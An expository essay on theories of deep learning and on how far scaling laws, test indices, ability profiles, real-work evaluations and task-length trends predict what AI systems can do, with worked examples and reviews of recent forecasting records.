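The slope is how fast the error rises as the weight increases, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the steps. Suppose a network has one weight, w, and its error is (w − 3)². If w starts at 0 and η is 0.1, the slope is −6, so w moves to 0.6, then to 1.08, and so on towards 3. A large AI system does this with hundreds of billions of weights, and the result is a black box.

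*Thoughts on learning mechanics*, a forum post by a researcher in the field, describes deep learning as the opposite of physics. Physicists usually find special cases first and the deeper laws later. In deep learning, the lowest-level laws are known from the start because people wrote them, but nobody knows what follows from them.

### The experiment with random labels

The first candidate for a theory was the one Kosoy had pointed to, computational learning theory. It gives guarantees like this one. If a learner chooses from H possible rules and finds one that fits m random examples perfectly, then with 99 per cent confidence its error rate on new examples is at most

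(ln H + 4.6) / m

For example, if each rule takes 20 bits to write down, there are about a million possible rules, and 1,000 examples are enough to guarantee an error rate below 2 per cent.

In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed how little such guarantees explain about neural networks. They trained networks on 50,000 small photographs in ten categories. One of the networks had about 1.6 million weights and recognised well over 80 per cent of new photographs. They then gave every training photograph a random label and trained the network again. It learned all 50,000 random labels but did no better than chance on new photographs.

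The network can therefore represent almost any labelling, so H is enormous. With 32 bits per weight, the formula guarantees only that the error rate is below about 730, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. The same network and training method succeeded with one set of labels and failed with the other, so any explanation of the success has to include the data. *The paper that killed deep learning theory* is named for the paper that reported this experiment, though it describes its own title as a bit of an exaggeration. *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics* suggests that training a network is more like teaching a student a skill than like fitting a statistical model, and expresses a strong suspicion that no full theory of deep learning exists.

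### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues make the strongest recent case that there will be a general theory. They call the theory they expect "learning mechanics" because it would describe how a network moves through its possible weights, as mechanics describes how objects move through space. Experiments would have to confirm each of its predictions.

One of their best examples starts from the rule for a single weight. With an error of (w − 3)², every step multiplies the distance from 3 by

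1 − η × c

where c is the curvature of the error, which is 2 in this case. The factor is 0.8, so the distance shrinks from 3 to 2.4 and then to 1.92. If the curvature were 25, the factor would be −1.5, and each step would overshoot to the other side and land further away than before. The steps get out of control whenever c is greater than 2/η, which is 20 here.

Real networks have curvature in an enormous number of directions, and it changes during training. Yet in 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that when they trained networks on all the data at each step, the greatest curvature followed a simple pattern, rising to about 2/η and then staying close to that value. Theorists later worked out, at least in outline, why the steps don't get out of control. The overshooting pushes the network towards regions where the error curves less. They still can't explain why the curvature rises, except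 in simplified networks.

Those simplified networks are also evidence. If a network only multiplies and adds, theorists can sometimes calculate its whole course of training. In 2014 Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed that such networks learn the strongest patterns in the data first, and that a pattern twice as strong takes about half as long to learn. For example, a network learning the properties of living things separates plants from animals before it separates birds from fish. Ordinary networks also tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones.

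Some of the theory already has a practical use. The best learning rate normally changes with the size of the network, and finding it by trial and error takes a lot of computation for a large one. By studying infinitely wide networks, theorists worked out how to scale the settings so that the best learning rate stays nearly the same. In 2022 Greg Yang and colleagues tuned a network with 40 million weights and transferred its settings to one with 6.7 billion. The large network did better than OpenAI's published model of the same size, and the tuning used 7 per cent as much computation as training the large network once.

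Simon and colleagues also point to similarities between networks with different designs. For example, image generators that are built differently can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. If many systems behave alike, the explanation probably lies in what they share rather than in the details of each. Simon and colleagues admit that the evidence for similar inner workings depends on how researchers measure similarity.

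### Objections to the new theory

*Quick paper review*, a forum post from April 2026, calls it ironic that a paper with such a confident title points to such weak applications. The reviewer thinks learning mechanics has mostly explained what experimenters already knew, with the notable exception of the scaled learning rates, which engineers could have found by experiment or with much simpler mathematics. A few days later, the reviewer reread some of the work on infinitely wide and deep networks, found parts of it much more interesting than expected, and published *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*.

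*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) compares the reach of these results with that of physics. The gravity that pulls an apple down also keeps the Moon in orbit. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as the apple is, so the inverse-square law predicts that its acceleration is about 3,600 times smaller, and it is. By contrast, most regularities in deep learning hold only in closely related settings. Nguyen accepts the work on infinite width and the scaling laws as exceptions, but notes that nobody can say in general when a network will be reliable on inputs unlike its training data.

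Simon and colleagues describe a test that would answer part of this criticism if a theory passed it. Each scaling law contains an exponent that researchers have to find by experiment, and a good theory should let them calculate it in advance. No theory can do this reliably yet. *Thoughts on learning mechanics* explains that the exponent depends on the data, the network's design and the training method all at once, so a theory could hardly get it right in many settings without accounting for all three.

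The reviewer's more serious objection is that even if learning mechanics achieves everything its supporters hope for, it won't explain the algorithms that any particular network has learned. The reviewer therefore doubts that it would deserve to be called a theory of deep learning.

### Theories of what a network has learned

Nguyen raises the possibility that no general theory can predict and measure intelligence, because the computations in a trained network may have no short description. A network's features have no standard properties like the mass, charge and spin that describe an electron. It is often unclear whether to explain a network's behaviour in terms of single neurons, whole layers, the training method or the data.

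Simon and colleagues accept part of this. They invite the reader to try writing a function that tells dogs from cats using the brightness of each pixel. Such functions are so hard to express mathematically that people invented deep learning to find them.

Some of what a network learns can't have a short description. Suppose it has memorised a million random seven-digit telephone numbers. Each takes about 23 bits to specify, so any complete account of what it knows must contain at least 23 million bits. Much ordinary knowledge is like this. Knowing why the capital of Burkina Faso is called Ouagadougou, for example, wouldn't let someone work out the names of other capitals.

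But an intricate trained network can still follow simple quantitative laws. In 2024 Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained language models on invented biographies and found that, after enough repetition, the models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per weight. At that rate, a model with a billion weights can hold about 2 billion bits of facts, though the law doesn't predict which facts. When the task itself is simple, the trained network may be simple too. The network that learned to add numbers by rotating around a circle can be described in a sentence.

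Whether a trained network has a compact theory therefore seems to depend largely on what it was trained on. This is why some researchers think we still need a theory of data. A commenter on *Quick paper review* argued that sophisticated theories of training have had so little to do with the leading AI systems that the important complexity must lie in the data. The reviewer replied that the learner matters too, since a rock can't generalise from any amount of data. Simon and colleagues want both a theory of the structure in data and a theory of how networks learn it.

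*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes another problem for a theory of data. A network may predict well because it has found a real cause, a stable correlation or an accident of its training data. A theory that predicts only the average error on familiar data will not distinguish these cases, even though the network will perform very differently on unfamiliar data in each.

The commenter gave an example of how far off such a theory is. Writing a program in Python is obviously more like writing one in Ruby, another programming language, than like designing a jet turbine. Predicting which new abilities a system would gain from training would require calculating such similarities, and nobody knows a principled way to do that from the error scores on the three tasks.

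## How well measurements predict what AI systems can do

Nobody can yet calculate from theory which abilities an AI system will gain from training, so forecasters measure existing systems and extend the trends. Many first use the amount of computing power used in training to predict how accurately a system will guess the next word of a text, then use that accuracy to predict which tasks the system can do. If both predictions were reliable, the No Model View would be wrong about AI systems, though it might still be right that no theory covers people and crows as well.

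### From computing power to prediction error

In pretraining, developers train a language model to predict text. They then measure its average prediction error, or loss, on text not used in training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given "I really like", the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. If it gives "chocolate" a probability of 0.4, its loss on that word is −ln 0.4, or about 0.92. A probability of 0.5 would give a loss of about 0.69. The model's overall loss is the average over all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the sample.

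In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add computing power, data and weights. A common form of this scaling law is

L = E + A × C^(−b)

where L is the loss and C is the computing power used in training. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited computing power, because nobody can fully predict what people will write. Researchers find E, A and b by fitting the curve to systems they have already trained.

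Kaplan and colleagues found that the exponent b was about 0.05. Ten times the computing power therefore multiplies the reducible part of the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of about 11 per cent. A thousand times the computing power cuts it by 29 per cent, and a million times cuts it by about half.

OpenAI accurately predicted the loss of GPT-4, which it released in 2023, by fitting a curve of loss against computing power to systems trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much computing power. This is good evidence against the No Model View, because the prediction was numerical and GPT-4 was far larger than any system used to make it.

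Researchers have had more trouble with the details of the curves. The 2020 results implied that a developer with ten times the computing power should make a system about five times as large and train it on about twice as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind repeated the work with different training settings and concluded that size and text should each grow about 3.2 times. To test this, they trained a system called Chinchilla with the same computing power as the company's earlier Gopher, but with a quarter of the weights and much more text, and it did better than Gopher on nearly every test.

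The constants in a scaling law also change when developers improve their data or methods. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small systems using public datasets and training recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs and methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. A scaling law fitted in 2019 would not have predicted either improvement.

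Some training methods help large systems much more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a method that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large ones 4 times as efficient. Researchers who tested it only on small systems would badly underestimate how much it helps large ones. Computing power therefore predicts loss reliably while training methods stay the same, but much less reliably when they change.

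### From prediction error to finished tasks

Most people want to know whether a system can fix a program or prove a theorem, and care about its loss only as a way to predict that. Small changes in accuracy can make a large difference to whether the system succeeds.

Suppose a system has to get all ten steps of a task right, and a mistake at one step doesn't affect the others. At 80 per cent accuracy per step, it completes the task 11 per cent of the time (0.8^10). At 90 per cent accuracy the success rate rises to 35 per cent, and at 99 per cent accuracy it rises to 90 per cent. A forecaster who knows only that the accuracy will be between 80 and 90 per cent can't say whether the system will complete one task in nine or one in three. Real systems can notice and correct their mistakes, so the forecaster would also need to know how often they do that.

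Multiple-choice tests have a different problem. Forecasters have to predict the probabilities a system gives to particular wrong answers as well as the right one, as Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues explained in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). Suppose a small system gives the right answer a probability of 0.02 and the most likely wrong answer 0.03, so it picks the wrong one. A larger system gives the right answer 0.04. It gets the question right if the wrong answer stays at 0.03, but not if the wrong answer rises to 0.05. Schaeffer and colleagues studied five families of AI systems on twelve tests and found that each step in turning probabilities into a score weakened the relationship with computing power.

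In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie and colleagues reanalysed published results and found that task scores improved smoothly and predictably with lower loss in only 39 per cent of cases. In the others, scores jumped suddenly, got worse, rose and then fell, or followed no clear trend. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment, such as measuring loss on a different sample of text, could change the pattern completely.

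Smaller systems were a good guide to GPT-4's performance on one test but not on another. OpenAI used much smaller systems to predict how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems. The prediction was good except on the easiest problems, where GPT-4 did worse than expected. In the other test, systems had to judge whether a bet had been sensible, even if it had turned out badly. Earlier systems had done worse on this test as they got larger, so extending the trend would have meant predicting a poor score for GPT-4, but it got nearly everything right.

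A system's average performance across many tasks is easier to predict than its performance on a single task. In 2024 Samir Gadre and colleagues predicted two systems' average error over a set of tasks from experiments that used a twentieth of the computing power. Such predictions help in judging whether the next system will be better overall, but are less helpful in judging whether it will be able to design a virus.

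### OpenAI's loss figures

In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of its systems going back to GPT-3.5. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes loss, which can also be expressed as perplexity, as a standard measure for comparing developers and as a basis for shared safety rules. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most techniques in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a system to predict a very large body of data.

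overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the figures. In the table, the typical probability is the one that would give the same loss if the system assigned it to every correct token.

| System | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| The system that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
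| Systems that OpenAI expects to have further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

A change from 40 to 47 per cent looks modest, and nobody knew beforehand that it would bring major new mathematics. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. This is strong evidence for the No Model View, because researchers could measure loss exactly but could match abilities to it only after seeing them. The forecast for losses of 0.68 to 0.70 doesn't specify which abilities will appear either, since "transformative" could describe almost any impressive new ability.

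The timing was also a surprise. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, analysed the data, and Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

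The acceleration in OpenAI's chart doesn't refute the scaling laws, because the chart shows loss by date, while the laws relate loss to computing power. Raschka would like to see the same chart with computing power in place of dates. Without it, outsiders can't tell how much of the acceleration came from larger training runs and how much from better methods.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a fairly ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research and a large amount of spare computing power all at once. If that is right, the seven-fold acceleration is mostly catching up, and it would be a mistake to extend the steep line far into the future. But the smooth trend before 2026 would also have been a poor guide, because it partly reflected an engineering problem that happened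 to get fixed.

Some of the change might come from the measurement itself. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this, but Mowshowitz doubts it. He also reports that OpenAI admits its sample of unseen code is small. Another worry is that newer systems divide text into tokens differently. If two systems predict a line of code equally well, each with a total loss of 8, the one that divides the line into 10 tokens has a loss of 0.8 per token, while the one that divides it into 8 has a loss of 1.0 per token.

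A larger problem with using loss to measure intelligence is that training continues after pretraining. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which a system practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss can forecast how strong a system is after pretraining but doesn't depend on this later stage. Lorica notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

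Loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, according to Mowshowitz, although these systems came out almost three years apart and the later one was far more capable. In 2026 loss began to fall much faster, but two indices based on test scores kept to their earlier trends. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a hypothesis from METR's researchers that the mismatch arises because systems differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. A forecaster who knew only the loss would have missed most of the progress before 2026 and probably overestimated the change in test scores that year.

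### One score from many tests

Forecasters can skip loss and start from test results instead. The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index. The index rests on a formula much like the one for chess ratings, with a test in place of the opponent:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the system's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. If a is 0.1, a system whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50 per cent. One 10 points more capable should score 73 per cent, and one 20 points more capable should score 88 per cent. Most systems have taken only some of the tests, but once Epoch AI has estimated the capabilities and difficulties, anyone can use the formula to predict a system's score on a test it hasn't taken.

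Measurements can predict what AI systems can do only if systems that do well on some tests also tend to do well on others. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac examined 591 language models on 12 tests and found a general factor, like the one in human test scores. The same year, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues found that one component accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation in test scores among publicly available systems, and three components for about 97 per cent. They used such components, along with GPT-4's scores on simpler tests, to predict how well it would carry out tasks as an agent, a system that takes a series of actions by itself.

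These results count against the strongest form of intelligence pluralism, because abilities that seem unrelated rise together in AI systems. They don't show why, since a general factor can appear without a general ability, as Thomson argued against Spearman. Developers with more money can also raise all the scores at once by buying more computing power and collecting practice material for every popular test. Many of the 591 models were variants of one another, so they weren't independent cases.

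A single overall score also hides differences in what systems are good at. In 2025 Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found that the next most important pattern after overall capability separated systems that were good at acting as agents but relatively weak at vision and mathematics from systems with the opposite profile. He called this pattern "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude systems, the clearest examples. Later systems differ in similar ways. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had an overall score of 166, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on mathematics but only 164 on software, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Someone who used the overall score to choose between them for writing programs would have picked the system that scored lower on software.

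Epoch AI's index is defined by two fixed points, as the Celsius scale once was. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the difference between them. Setting these values doesn't show that a step from 130 to 140 is the same amount of capability as a step from 150 to 160, and Michell demanded evidence of that kind. The steps are equal only in that they have the same effect in the index's formula.

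Whether AI progress appears to have accelerated depends partly on which tests are used. Epoch AI found that the highest score rose by about 14 points a year after developers introduced reasoning systems, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, in September 2024. Among other systems, it had risen by 6 points a year. But one of the four measures of progress that Epoch AI compared, an index based on a programming test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. That test allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training may not have focused on such conditions.

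The trend also depends on which company's systems are in the lead. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of forum posts that began in 2024, notes that OpenAI's progress on the index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The line through the best system at each date combines both companies' progress. A forecaster could fit that line very closely without knowing that either change was coming.

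### Ability profiles

Instead of one score, Lexin Zhou and colleagues (2025) give each system a profile of many abilities, in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. Their method has four steps:

1. Define 18 scales for what a question demands, such as reasoning, attention or knowledge of a particular field, with written descriptions of each level from 0 to 5 and above.
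2. Have a language model rate every test question on every scale. They did this for about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems.
3. Give the questions to an AI system and find, for each scale, the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. These levels make up its ability profile.
4. Train a simple program to predict from a question's 18 ratings whether the system will get it right, then use the program on new questions.

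A system that knows many facts but reasons poorly will probably fail a question that needs a lot of reasoning but little specialist knowledge, though it might do well on a question about rare diseases. A single overall score couldn't show which of these questions the system is likely to get right.

In a summary of the work, Microsoft Research reported that ability profiles predicted whether systems such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B would succeed with about 88 per cent accuracy. That figure is less impressive if the systems get most questions right, because always predicting success would be 80 per cent accurate for a system that answers 80 per cent of questions correctly. Stronger evidence is that ability profiles did better than programs that learned directly from the wording of the questions, especially on tasks and benchmarks that the programs hadn't seen in training.

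This is the best result here against the claim that measuring intelligence predicts nothing about new cases. The questions, like the letter puzzles in the C-Test by Hernández-Orallo, who also worked on the profiles, can be rated for difficulty before any AI system tries them. But the result supports pluralism more than realism, since it relies on 18 scales. The method also covers already written questions with clear right answers, and a day's work in an office is harder to rate in advance.

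### Test scores and paid work

Epoch AI tested this more directly by giving AI systems its own staff's work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the October version, in which six systems attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The graders held the systems to the same standards as people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65 per cent. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index were also close, so in this case the index was a fair guide to which systems would do equally well.

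A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the successors of those two systems, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. They were roughly level at the top of the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent on the work tasks, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. None of the six systems tested met the standard for an employee on any task.

With only 11 tasks, some of the gap might be luck. If the difference between two equally good systems varied by about 25 points from task to task, its average over 11 tasks would typically vary by 25/√11, or about 7.5 points. A gap of 17 points would then be surprising but not impossible.

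The gap also depends on the kind of work. The research firm SemiAnalysis built a benchmark called GDPx from 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law, finance and biology. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra came first on the benchmark, though it did badly at software engineering. Both tests sample valuable work but put different systems first, so no single number could have predicted both results.

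The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI system completes a real freelance project at least as well as a paid professional did. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives results for three systems that also have scores on Epoch AI's index.

| System | Epoch Capabilities Index | 90% range for the index | Freelance projects completed |
|---|---|---|---|
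| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 156.4 to 161.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 157.7 | 155.6 to 159.8 | 8.3% |

The index correctly ranks Claude Fable 5 first of the three, but it did not predict that the model would complete about twice as many projects as either of the others. The other two placed in the reverse order of their scores, though those scores are too close to rank them confidently.

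Hong and colleagues give several reasons why systems do better on benchmarks than at work. Test makers favour tasks that a computer can grade, they often set the difficulty by what earlier AI systems could do, and developers sometimes train systems for the tests, as schools prepare pupils for the SAT. METR's *Notes* describe a study in which the people who maintain the software would have rejected roughly half of the programs that had passed the automatic checks in a popular software benchmark.

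Mercor, a company that supplies expert work for AI training, wrote new tasks in the style of an existing benchmark of office work and tested five systems on both sets. All five scored 13 to 27 percentage points lower on the new tasks. Claude Fable 5 came last on the original benchmark, with 78.6 per cent, but first on the new tasks, with 65.3 per cent. Mercor has a commercial interest in showing that new tasks are needed, and its tasks may be harder. But if they were equally harder for every system, the order wouldn't have changed so much. The most likely explanation is that some developers had tuned their systems to the published tasks, so those tasks were no longer a random sample in Shieber's sense.

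*On the Measure of a Model* argues from gaps like these that researchers should measure generality instead of intelligence, where generality means the range of tasks a system can do and how reliably it does them. It argues that intelligence has no stable definition and that tests of abstract puzzle-solving don't predict how well systems do practical work. On this view, researchers can study generality by itself as a problem of learning many tasks at once, and intelligence isn't a hidden cause of it.

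A clear advantage of the proposal is that anyone can count completed tasks without settling what intelligence is. If tasks share some structure, success on a broad sample is also evidence of how a system will do on other tasks from the same source. But someone still has to choose the source, and the choice can change which system wins, as it did between Epoch AI's tasks and GDPx. The argument also underrates the general factor, which helps predict some practical results. A sensible compromise would be to report how well a system does on several kinds of work, much as Zhou and colleagues report several abilities.

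### Task lengths and the forecasting record

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that systems can complete, where length is the time a person needs to do the task. If a system succeeds at half the software tasks that take a person an hour, its 50 per cent time horizon is one hour. Hours seem to provide a natural unit, which test scores lack.

Equal increases in how long a task takes people don't make it equally harder for AI systems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that took people 30 minutes were only slightly harder for the systems than tasks that took 2 minutes, but difficulty rose steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are ten-fold increases. A straight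 trend in hours can hide a change in how fast systems are improving, or suggest one that never happened.

The trend has also changed. METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every 7 months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on a later update, reports a doubling time of about 3.5 months for more recent systems. Each estimate fitted the data available at the time. If the leading system has a horizon of one hour today, the leading system in two years would have a horizon of about 11 hours at the first rate and about 116 hours, or nearly three working weeks, at the second.

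Extending the trend line can also overestimate what AI systems can do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons estimated from test scores with data OpenAI and Google released about work inside the companies. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the estimates for the same systems were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The estimate for the best systems in September 2026 was 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's figure was about 12 minutes.

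Those comparisons are rough because staff choose which work to hand to an AI system, and some of what they ask for may be impossible. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect system would only just reach an 80 per cent success rate. METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also acknowledge in their November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that those capabilities are getting harder to measure. Still, a few impossible requests cannot fully explain an error by a factor of 30.

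Forecasters have more often underestimated AI progress than overestimated it. Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Members of the public and superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting world events, missed by the most. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined 90 billion dollars in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it was 100 billion by July. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

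Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted that by the end of 2026 AI systems would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. They reached 94 per cent by September.

Naam's comparison suggests that forecasters can't correct their errors by raising every estimate, because doing so would make forecasts of unsupervised work inside AI companies worse. Progress can exceed expectations in mathematics and revenue while falling short in the length of task that a system can reliably finish. Forecasters need to know which quantities will exceed expectations, and nobody has a theory that predicts this. The record therefore supports the No Model View as a claim about present knowledge. It can't show that a better theory is out of reach, since most of these forecasters weren't using one.

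### Whether a fitted curve is a theory

Scaling laws are curves that researchers have drawn through data, but that alone is not a good reason for a supporter of the No Model View to dismiss them, because the ideal gas law began in much the same way. In 1662 Robert Boyle published measurements showing that when he compressed trapped air, its pressure multiplied by its volume stayed nearly constant. Nobody could yet derive this from the motion of molecules, but people could already use it to predict the pressure at other volumes.

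A more important difference is that the gas constant R is the same for every gas, while developers have to re-estimate a scaling law's constants A, E and b when they change the data or the training method. A scaling law is therefore far less general than the gas law.

The history of spectral lines shows what a theory adds to a good curve. Hot hydrogen gives off light at certain wavelengths only. In 1885 Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, found a formula that fitted the four known visible lines:

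wavelength = 364.6 × n² / (n² − 4) nanometres, for n = 3, 4, 5 and 6

For n = 7 the formula gives 397.0 nanometres, and Balmer learned that other scientists had already measured a line there. The formula could predict new lines, but nobody knew where 364.6 came from or what to expect from other elements. In 1913 Niels Bohr derived the formula from a theory of the atom. The theory let him calculate 364.6 from the mass and charge of the electron and Planck's constant, and show that certain lines in starlight came from helium, not hydrogen.

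Scaling laws for loss fit the data but lack a theory that explains them, roughly like Balmer's formula for hydrogen's spectral lines before Bohr. Simon and colleagues hope that a theory of deep learning will eventually supply the exponents. Researchers don't yet have a curve linking loss to performance on particular tasks that works most of the time. Epoch AI's index and the ability profiles of Zhou and colleagues predict some new results, but they depend on new systems and tasks resembling old ones, and they can't be used to predict when the resemblance will end. Reinforcement learning changed the relationship between loss and test scores within about a year, and none of the curves fitted before 2024 included a term for it.

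OpenAI's figures suggest a fair test for any theory that aims to do better. Before anyone trains a system with a loss of 0.69, the theory's supporters could publish lists of the tasks such a system will be able to do and the tasks it will still fail, with an expected success rate for each task.
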